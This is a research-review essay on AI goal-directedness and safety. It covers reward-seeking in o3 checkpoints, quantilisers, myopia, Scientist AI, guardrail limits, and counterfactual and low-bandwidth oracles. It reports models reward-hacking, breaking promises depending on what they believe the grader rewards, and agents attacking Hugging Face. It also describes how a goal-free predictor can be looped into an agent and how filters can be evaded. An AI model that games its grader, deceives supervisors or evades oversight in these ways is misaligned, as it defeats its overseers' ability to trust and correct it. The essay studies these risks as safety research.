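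They then studied four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. One set of experiments used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, while their handling of conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

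Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its programming task without it. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

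In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the higher rate before reading any documents, so the big change was the drop to 9%. Someone who tested only the copy that broke it 9% of the time might have concluded that it was honest. The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

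These results are the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can strengthen a goal that works across tasks, but they come from one training run and mostly from programming. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, so a model may seek reward in programming tasks but not in conversation. Their method can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. That distinction matters for concerns about long-term scheming, because a model that seeks only a high score on its current task has less reason to make long-term plans.

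### Why training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an online essay about a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 kinds of task. Training strengthens a trick that works on only one kind about once in every 1,000 tasks. Working out what the grader rewards may help with all of them, so it can overtake the separate tricks even if the model seldom does it at first. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to overtake them.

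If this is right, the varied training that developers use partly to help models handle unfamiliar tasks could also teach models to focus on the grader instead of the task. But a toy model can only show that this mechanism is possible. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

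Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to cheat on tests through direct training in reward hacking. The original shifted towards the grader's preferred programming style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. The effect was smaller in a second model, Kimi K2.5, where the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

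Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This fits the overall fall in reasoning about evasion that Alparslan and colleagues found in an Olmo 3 model. OpenAI's training may have been longer or more varied, or o3 may have been better at recognising graders, but nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

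Meinke, one of the researchers on the o3 study, goes further and writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The failure on Olmo 3 is a reason for caution about that claim, although other recent models show signs of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. They also cite METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Awareness of a grader is a weaker finding than a goal of pleasing it, since a model could notice the grader and still do the task properly.

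### How the findings fit together

The experiments appear to disagree because they concern different goals. Models in 2025 didn't try very hard to stack blocks, and their errors on long tasks were erratic, yet o3 changed its behaviour sharply when its beliefs about the grader changed. A model might neglect the user's goal because it is pursuing a high score. For instance, if training had rewarded quick answers that looked plausible, a model might well measure each block only once.

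A model can also have a consistent goal but make mistakes in pursuing it. The late o3 checkpoint reliably favoured the grader on average, but it would presumably still make erratic mistakes on a long and difficult task. Those mistakes could stop it from carrying out an ambitious plan, which gives some protection against a single agent that has only one chance.

Unreliability is much weaker protection if a system can keep trying. Suppose an agent has only a 1% chance of breaking into a computer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, many unreliable agents can be more dangerous than their individual performance suggests.

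The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are the clearest case of persistent pursuit of an unwanted goal. Levine notes that hundreds of them adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, which no human had supplied. Meinke attributes the attack to reward-seeking, arguing that training can't have rewarded hacking Hugging Face specifically, so the agents must have worked out that it would help their scores. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, since some of the agents' activity was only loosely connected to any score.

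The incident also shows how quickly laboratory results go out of date. Everitt and colleagues tested no reasoning models because the ones they tried kept inventing the simulation's replies, making systematic testing difficult. About a year later, agents were coordinating an attack on a real company. The two most goal-directed models in the block-stacking tests were also the newest of the eight, so the 2025 scores probably understate how persistently current models pursue a task. The o3 results may overstate or understate the behaviour of newer models, which have had different reinforcement learning and, unlike the o3 checkpoints, safety training before release. Everitt and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues have published their code, so others can repeat their tests on newer models.

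## Does the threat go away if the system has no goal or optimises less?

Some models already pursue goals their users never gave them, such as pleasing a grader. Developers could respond by making a system optimise less, or by building one with no goals. In the account of agency as optimisation plus influence, a misaligned system with no goals would be dormant. Optimising less is a partial version of the same remedy.

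### Satisficers

A maximiser looks for the best available option, while a satisficer, to use the economist Herbert Simon's term, accepts any option that is good enough. An AI that aims to make at least 100 paperclips might seem much safer than one that makes as many as it can, because it has no obvious reason to continue after the hundredth.

Whether a system stops after reaching a modest goal depends on how developers write the goal. Suppose utility is 1 if there are at least 100 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the system maximises expected utility. Once it has made 100, there is still a small chance that it miscounted. Making a thousand more, recounting them and guarding them against theft might raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, so a maximiser keeps going even though its goal is modest. Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

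A true satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility is above a threshold, such as 0.95. It doesn't need to maximise expected utility, but nothing makes it favour mild plans either. Ordering a box of paperclips and seizing a factory both pass the threshold, so the system picks whichever acceptable plan it considers first. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that building a maximiser to pursue the goal would also pass.

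### Quantilisers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that does favour ordinary plans. A quantiliser works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution P, which gives the probability of each action according to a source people trust, such as records of what human employees do.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
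4. Choose among these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

When q is 1, the system just imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks, it behaves more like a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be fine, but a hard search for an extreme apple might consider only bad ones.

The rule comes with a guarantee. The actions that survive step 3 have a total base probability of q, so making their probabilities add up to 1 means dividing each by q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. (*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives an exact formula that also covers ties at the cut-off.) If c(x) is the cost of action x and is never negative, then

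E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x) = E_P[c]/q,

where Q(x) is the probability that the quantiliser chooses x. Its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base cost.

Suppose an AI handles a firm's payments, the base distribution is what trained clerks do, and q = 0.1. One clerk's action in 100,000 causes a loss of $1 million and the rest cost nothing, so the expected base cost is $10 per action. In the worst case, all the harmful actions rank in the top tenth, which raises the chance of choosing one to 1 in 10,000 and the expected cost to $100, ten times the base cost. If none of them ranks that high, the cost is zero. If a harmful action had the highest score, a maximiser would lose $1 million every time.

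The bound is attractive because it holds for every kind of harm, including harms that nobody thought to write down, but it applies only to a single choice. If the AI quantilises six choices in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become 10⁶ times as likely. A six-step fraud that clerks would commit by chance once in a billion attempts could then happen once in a thousand. Developers can avoid this by quantilising whole plans, but they then need a trusted base distribution over those plans. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions come from. Records of human behaviour include fraud, and for a task that no human has managed, even the top tenth of human attempts may contain no success.

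The base distribution also matters more than q for power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* analyses quantilisers among other decision rules, and the earlier choice between shutting down and entering a room with two spots shows why the base distribution matters. If it makes the three final states equally likely, and q is 2/3, the system picks at random between the best two. Averaged over the six ways to arrange the rewards, it shuts down a third of the time, just as a maximiser does. If the base distribution instead gives shutdown a 98% probability, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 shuts down 90% of the time on average. The protection therefore comes from imitating something that accepts shutdown, not from weak optimisation alone.

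Someone also has to choose how hard the system should optimise. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a related agent that relies on a fixed threshold, and leaves open how such an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns. The case for optimising less relies on the intuition that a system has to search harder to find a way of cheating than to find the behaviour its developers want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that a general limit on optimisation would be worthwhile even if this is true, because it would make the system worse at planning and acting on every task, including harmless ones. The intuition can also be false, as in the OpenAI evaluations that had no legitimate solution, where cheating was the only way to score.

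A further difficulty concerns testing. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines start optimising for it. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways this can happen, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation:

- Regressional: the highest scores are partly luck. The best of 1,000 exam results probably overstates that student's ability.
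- Causal: raising the measure doesn't raise what people care about. Basketball players are tall, but playing basketball doesn't make anyone taller.
- Extremal: the measure and the real aim come apart at extreme values, where nobody has checked that they agree.
- Adversarial: another optimiser, which may have arisen inside the system, exploits the measure.

Adversarial failures are especially hard to observe at low levels of optimisation, so a weakened system may pass its tests without revealing much about what a stronger version would do.

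### Myopia

A myopic system optimises only for the near future. For example, a reinforcement learning agent with a discount rate of zero maximises only its next reward. Such an agent should have no reason to gather resources or behave well now to gain something later.

Myopia can prevent some kinds of cheating without making a system worse at everything. Suppose a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward if the program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach it to write tests so easy that anything passes. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in 2025 by having an overseer score the tests when the model writes them, regardless of whether the program later passes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends this method because it removes the incentive for elaborate schemes while leaving short-term performance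 intact. The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, and it works only if the overseer can recognise a good step before seeing its results.

Myopia can also fail even when every learner has a short-sighted objective, as David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round but raised it in the next. If cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 2 points in the next round, for example, the agent earns more in the long run by always cooperating, but a myopic agent should always defect.

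The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but the outer loop compared total scores over many rounds, and agents that happened to cooperate scored higher. The outer loop therefore produced agents that gave up immediate reward to improve their own future circumstances.

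The researchers found something similar in a simulated news site, where a recommender learned only to predict the next click. With the outer loop, the recommender caused larger changes in which users came back and what they were interested in. It was shifting the data it would later predict, although nothing in its objective rewarded that. The effect was smaller when the researchers moved the learners between environments so that none inherited the results of its own earlier choices.

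Developers who want a myopic system therefore have to check both the formula used to train each version and every process that selects between versions. For example, a company that releases several myopic models and keeps the one with the best yearly results is running an outer loop.

### How Scientist AI is meant to stay free of goals

Unlike quantilisers and myopic agents, Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to have no goals. A team at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is now developing it. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, compares it to the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about where it lands. The design relies on three measures.

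Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote, so they can also learn to imitate those people's goals. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so did not help their users. The developers plan instead to attribute claims in the training data to their sources. For example, "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true even though the claim he made is false. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on the raw text might begin to repeat them, while a model trained on attributed claims would mainly learn more about the people who make them. Only direct measurements, the results of running programs and proven statements enter the data as facts. The system has to estimate whether any other claim is true from how well that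 claim explains the rest of the evidence.

The system has two parts. An estimator takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments. It can be creative and even produce misleading arguments, because nothing it proposes counts until the estimator has assessed it. The developers therefore concentrate on keeping the estimator neutral.

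Finally, the estimator gets no training signal from the consequences of its predictions, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Training scores it only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. If one of its forecasts caused a panic, the panic would not affect that training run. This rule excludes reinforcement learning based on real-world outcomes. It also prevents developers from choosing between saved versions based on how they performed after release, which is the sort of outer loop that undid myopia in Krueger's experiment. The estimator can still predict the consequences of an answer when someone asks, because forecasting an outcome is different from being rewarded for it.

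*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified example of what a fully consequence-invariant estimator can't do. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the estimator's forecasts affect the odds. The two directions are otherwise alike, so any pull the estimator exerts above zero must have a mirror image below zero. It therefore can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Consequence invariance excludes arbitrary preferences between equivalent futures, but not every kind of steering.

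The developers add a guardrail that decides whether to release an answer. Suppose a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the estimator puts the probability at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause an outcome its designers have listed as harmful, and compares this with the risk of withholding it. In LawZero's example, the estimated probability of harm from release is 30%, so the system withholds the prediction. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a 2026 talk, Bengio proposes using the same kind of system to monitor other AI agents and block dangerous inputs or outputs.

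### The safety bound

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues also proves a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous estimator. "Dangerous" means that releasing its answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount. In simplified notation, the result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

To define R, the researchers group all possible estimators by their training score. R is the largest share of dangerous estimators in any group when the network's initial settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous estimators in any group.

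The argument that R is tiny relies on the need for many coordinated errors. One wrong answer is unlikely to cause a major catastrophe, especially with a guardrail, so a dangerous estimator would have to consistently understate the risk on many related questions. If it had to err in a particular direction on 30 questions, and the direction of each error were an independent coin flip, the chance would be about one in a billion. If training then made such estimators at most 1,000 times more common, the bound would be about one in a million.

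These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured R or C for a working system. C matters most, and the proof assumes a limit on it. Competent estimators, like dangerous ones, are extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them anyway, so rarity at the start provides no safety by itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in training favours dangerous estimators over harmless ones with the same score, because consequences play no part in it. This is plausible if danger and accuracy are unrelated. But if the mechanisms that help a network predict clever agents also make it easy for the network to become one, C could be large.

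The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, agents that people build on top of the estimator, or interactions between several estimators. The paper specifies what the source-attribution process must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

### Eliminating agency or reducing risk?

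Bengio and colleagues' claims about the three pillars of agency have become more cautious. In 2025, they wrote that removing a single pillar is "sufficient to eliminate agency altogether". In the 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that removing any one "substantially reduces the associated risks".

The two statements are compatible because one is about agency and the other is about risk. The claim about agency is almost true by definition, since the 2025 paper calls a system agentic only if it has all three pillars. The same paper was already more cautious about risk. It claimed only to deal with "most categories" of loss of control, and its design restricts two pillars in case one restriction fails.

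The 2026 wording is still better because each pillar is a matter of degree, and no known training method can guarantee that a system has exactly zero goal-directedness. A system can also contribute to harm without being an agent.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A system that can predict what agents will do can help someone build an agent. A user could ask Scientist AI what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This loop would pursue the goal even though Scientist AI itself had none. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could do this deliberately or by accident.

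They propose that a second copy of Scientist AI should assess the risk of each question and answer, alongside laws and limits on access. Fornasiere and colleagues would also restrict the public to factual questions and forbid questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. These rules would make the loop harder to build but would also exclude many useful forecasts, because elections, markets and wars depend on what agents do.

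Even with these defences, a goal-free estimator can be part of a system that has goals. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one component among several. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch and Scientist AI forecasts the consequences, while other parts of the system provide independent verification and operational controls.

### Goals that emerge in training

Training might also produce a goal that nobody intended. Training a network only to predict could in principle produce what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that runs its own search. It might answer nearly every question accurately but distort the few answers that matter to its goal.

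The 2025 reply relies on a preference for simpler theories. Scientist AI gives each theory a starting probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. A theory with ten extra bits of hidden agenda therefore starts out 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less likely, and an elaborate agenda would need many more bits. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the network needs for its predictions, which should make them less accurate. The argument is reasonable for ideal probabilities but weaker for a real neural network, which only approximates them and might store a goal in a form that doesn't appear in any written theory.

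Bengio and colleagues replied in 2026 that a hidden optimiser must either appear in the system's written explanations or make a coordinated set of errors, which their safety bound treats as rare. They concede that some of a network's internal knowledge may never appear in its explanations, but argue that the bound doesn't require a full solution to this problem.

Experiments on current models give the proposal some indirect support. o3 sided with its grader more strongly as reinforcement learning continued, which fits the idea that rewarding results can create unwanted goals. But this doesn't show that a system trained without such rewards will have no goals. Only tests on a capable version of Scientist AI could show that.

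### A dangerous plan from a system without goals

Even if the system never acquires a goal, people will ask it for ways to achieve theirs. The online essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells the story of a language model with no wishes, no memory between answers and no interest in the outside world. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs all the code.

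The model has given a good answer, because trying many ideas automatically is an effective way to get paperclips. It hasn't tried to escape or deceive anyone. But if the user ran the program, some of the new code might improve the program itself, coordinate the copies and spread to other computers. The result would be an agent, even though the model that wrote the program was not.

According to the essay, the danger comes mainly from how good the answers are. The most effective plans for an ambitious aim will often involve powerful means, and agents are among the most powerful available. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't help, because it can recommend calling another model. Asking only for advice on running a factory doesn't help either if the best advice is to invent self-replicating machines.

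A commenter objected that most highly optimised outputs are harmless, such as a measurement of a plank's length to the nearest atom. The author replied that this is safe because the answer can only be a number. If the user asked for the shortest program that would get the measurement made, the answer could be dangerous, because a program can do almost anything. On this view, developers can make a strong optimiser safer by restricting what its answers can be. This is one of the better arguments for an estimator that outputs only probabilities.

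However, the restriction is easy to undo. Someone could generate a million plans, use the estimator to estimate each one's probability of success, and choose the plan most likely to succeed. The estimator plus this loop is a strong optimiser. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of reward maximisation, and they rely on the guardrail to reject harmful plans. The loop could also quantilise, picking at random from the better plans that a trusted group of people might have suggested, though this would make it somewhat less effective.

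Another critic complained that the essay reads more like a story than an argument, and that it separates planning from acting too sharply, since an agent has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan. The author answered that the program in the story does keep thinking, because it asks the model for each next step. The criticism is still partly fair, because the essay shows how a goal-free model could produce a dangerous agent but gives no reason to think this is likely with any particular model or question.

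The story also shows that human review has a much better chance of working when the model has no goal. The user reads the program, sees what it does and decides not to run it. If the model had aimed to get the program run, it could have disguised the program or argued for it. Without a goal, it does nothing to get its plan adopted. The protection from human review disappears if people let software run whatever the model writes, as users of language model agents now routinely do.

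### Can a filter catch every dangerous answer?

The guardrail has to recognise dangerous answers, and there are mathematical limits on how well any filter can do this. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) studied filters that check a language model's inputs or outputs without access to its internals. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they proved that some models respond to harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from innocent ones. They also proved that in some settings no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from safe ones, even if it has more computing power than the model.

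Ball and colleagues apply these results to Scientist AI. If its guardrail is weaker than the agent it monitors, the guardrail can't reliably block every harmful prompt. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guardrail is equally capable. They also question using one copy of Scientist AI to check another, since the second copy seems unnecessary if the design makes the first trustworthy. Finally, they suggest that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is, which a system that never acts can't do.

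The results show that no filter of these kinds works for every possible model. The proofs use models constructed for the purpose, so they don't show that filters fail on most real ones. Ball and colleagues accept that their models are contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks.

The theorem about prompts also requires the filter to let innocent prompts through. A guardrail that blocks everything it can't show to be safe would avoid the result, but it would also refuse many harmless requests. Fornasiere and colleagues cite more hopeful work in computer science, in which a weak but trusted checker can verify claims from a powerful, untrusted source if the source has to supply a proof the checker can follow. A checker can easily verify that two large numbers multiply to a third, but nobody knows how to write such a proof for the claim that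 a business plan will not hurt anyone.

One reason to check a system that is already supposed to be trustworthy is that both safeguards might be imperfect. But two copies of Scientist AI would probably share some blind spots, so the second would add less protection than an independent check.

### Accidents without goals

The dormant case leaves out ordinary accidents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its trading software. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new code on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The new code reused a switch that had once controlled an abandoned function, and on the eighth server the switch turned that function back on.

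That function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer. But engineers had moved the counter that made it stop, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. While trying to fix this, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

The software had a lot of influence, but the losses didn't serve any aim it had. It didn't search for ways to lose money or adapt to market events. It had no goal under any definition of goal-directedness that requires more than following a fixed rule.

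This doesn't refute the original claim that a system without optimisation can't cause the catastrophe people fear from a misaligned agent. In that scenario, the system works around obstacles, hides what it is doing and resists attempts to stop it. Knight's software did none of these things, and the losses ended when staff disconnected it. The account also allows for exceptions, since it says only that a dormant system will "probably" do nothing.

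But the case does refute the broader idea that a system is harmless if it has no goal. The size of an accident depends on what the system controls, and the same kind of mistake in software that could launch nuclear weapons might kill millions of people. A system without goals won't work against the people trying to control it, but it still needs ordinary safety engineering. An automatic cap on the value of the shares Knight's software could hold would have limited the software's influence and ended the losses much sooner.

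## Does the threat go away if the system cannot act on the world?

The other half of the original claim, about sponges (systems that optimise strongly but have no influence), is true if taken strictly. If a computer runs in a sealed room and nobody ever sees its outputs, its choice of outputs makes no difference. But such a system is also useless, because an output can benefit people only by changing what they believe or do.

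Any useful output therefore gives a system some influence. In practice, the threat depends on how much influence the system has, through whom, and whether it has a reason to use that influence for its own ends.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, but some of its answers can affect the events they predict. If a trusted oracle forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers call such a prediction performative. A forecast of the next eclipse is not performative, because it can't affect when the eclipse happens.

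Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is 30% or higher, many of them withdraw their money and the true chance is 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would therefore both be accurate. The oracle could honestly publish either one, and its choice largely determines what happens to the bank.

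Developers might train the oracle with a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. This scoring rule is "proper", meaning that an oracle whose forecasts can't affect events does best by reporting the true probability. An accurate forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast. The oracle would therefore publish 5%, and the bank would probably survive.

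This good result is luck. If the true chance were 10% when depositors stayed calm and 97% when they panicked, the penalties would be 0.09 and about 0.03, so the oracle would score better by causing the run. The rule rewards certainty, whether or not the more certain outcome is better for people.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) analyses a smoother version of the bank example, in which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate. The paper shows that, for any yes-or-no event, proper scoring rules favour the lowest or highest accurate forecast over those in between. In its example, the squared penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives the oracle no reason to prefer a safe bank to one that will probably collapse.

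An oracle may even score better by being inaccurate. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% plus half of whatever the oracle forecasts. The only accurate forecast is 60%, which has an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 100% exaggerates the danger, but it raises the true chance to 80% and has an expected penalty of only 0.20.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases are common. In their simulations of 948 random problems with five possible outcomes each, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, out of a possible maximum of about 1.41.

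Better scoring rules help only partly. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But that rule must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which is impractical for training. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model of yes-or-no forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, in which one gains only what the other loses. A predictor would then gain nothing by making the world easier to predict if that helped both equally.

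Another approach is to train the oracle as if its forecasts had no effect on the outcomes. It then tends to settle on an accurate forecast, but which one depends on accidents such as its starting point. In the first bank example, an oracle that starts with low forecasts will see few runs and settle on 5%, while one that starts with high forecasts will see many and settle on 90%. The oracle still influences the bank, but it doesn't choose its forecast for the effect it will have.

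In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes explain why this difference matters for a very capable oracle. Life is chaotic, so an oracle that steers events towards predictability might favour a world in which all humans are dead. Asking it to pick the forecast that is best for humanity would bring back the alignment problem that oracles were supposed to avoid. They would prefer an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own answers, but they don't know how to make training more likely to produce one.

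### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose an oracle that earns its reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle gives an answer.
2. With a small probability, a random process hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
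4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity people asked about, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the expected value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it. Even so, it has no reason to give that answer. If the answer is erased, nobody reads it, and if it is not erased, the oracle's reward is zero whatever it answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal graph in which the actual world has no effect on the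 oracle's reward.

The design is especially useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want a forecast of danger to be a self-negating prophecy. Suppose a bank has a 60% chance of failing if nobody warns the regulator. The regulator will rescue it after any forecast of 30% or more, which cuts the chance to 5%. No published forecast can be accurate, because one below 30% leaves the chance at 60% and any other reduces it to 5%. A counterfactual oracle would answer 60%, and the regulator would rescue the bank.

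Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a public prediction of 6 raised a company's profit from 6 to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone saw them. The error stayed well above zero when people saw the predictions, because the network was predicting what profits would have been if nobody had seen them.

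In this experiment, the network has no incentive to inflate profits, but its public predictions still inflate them by 1.8. The design stops the oracle from gaining anything by using its influence, which weakens the connection between optimisation and influence but removes neither.

The design also has several practical requirements:

- The automatic system must be able to check the answer after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's advice.
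- Nobody must be able to tamper with the automatic system. If people could build another AI that rewarded the oracle after erasures, the oracle might have a reason to help bring that AI about.
- People must not ask another oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.
- Developers must accept slow and expensive training, since the oracle learns only from the erased cases.

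Rubi and Johannes add that operators would probably want an answer to every question, so they might rephrase a question whose answer was erased. Separate companies could cause the same problem without breaking any rule. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind might each have a counterfactual oracle that forecasts the same price. Each oracle would make its forecast for the case where nobody sees its own answer but people see the other's.

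If a prediction from either oracle has the same effect on the company with a profit of 6, each oracle expects a profit of 4.2 plus 60% of the other's prediction. Their predictions are consistent with each other only when both are 10.5, which is also the only public prediction that would fulfil itself. Together, the oracles have arrived at a self-fulfilling prediction, even though each was designed to ignore such predictions. Checking each system separately would miss this, as with the collective agents discussed earlier.

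### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people give it, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies. They leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. Even a superintelligent oracle would struggle to persuade anyone to free it with a single "yes". A short list is also less likely to include a strange answer that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

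Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one earns its reward when people read its answers, so it can help with questions that only people can judge. For example, a foundation deciding which research project to fund could fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation doesn't have to define "better" in advance, because it can judge the results.

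The oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles creates a similar risk. Suppose people believe that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can't check the first half before they get the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

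A short list also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. In the first bank example, an oracle that could say only "below 30%" or "30% or higher" would send a single bit, and people's response to it could destroy the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. "Which share will rise most?" is a poor question, because investors may buy whichever share the oracle names.

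### Penalising impact

A system that acts directly needs a different kind of limit. An impact measure penalises an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. *Four Ways An Impact Measure Could Help Alignment* lists limiting influence as one possible use of such a measure, so that an AI with a narrow task has no reason to make large changes to the world.

The best-known version is attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe in *Conservative Agency*. It gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and checks how each action would change the agent's ability to achieve them. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. They serve only to measure its options, much as the definition of power in the power-seeking theorems does. The agent's reward becomes

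R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

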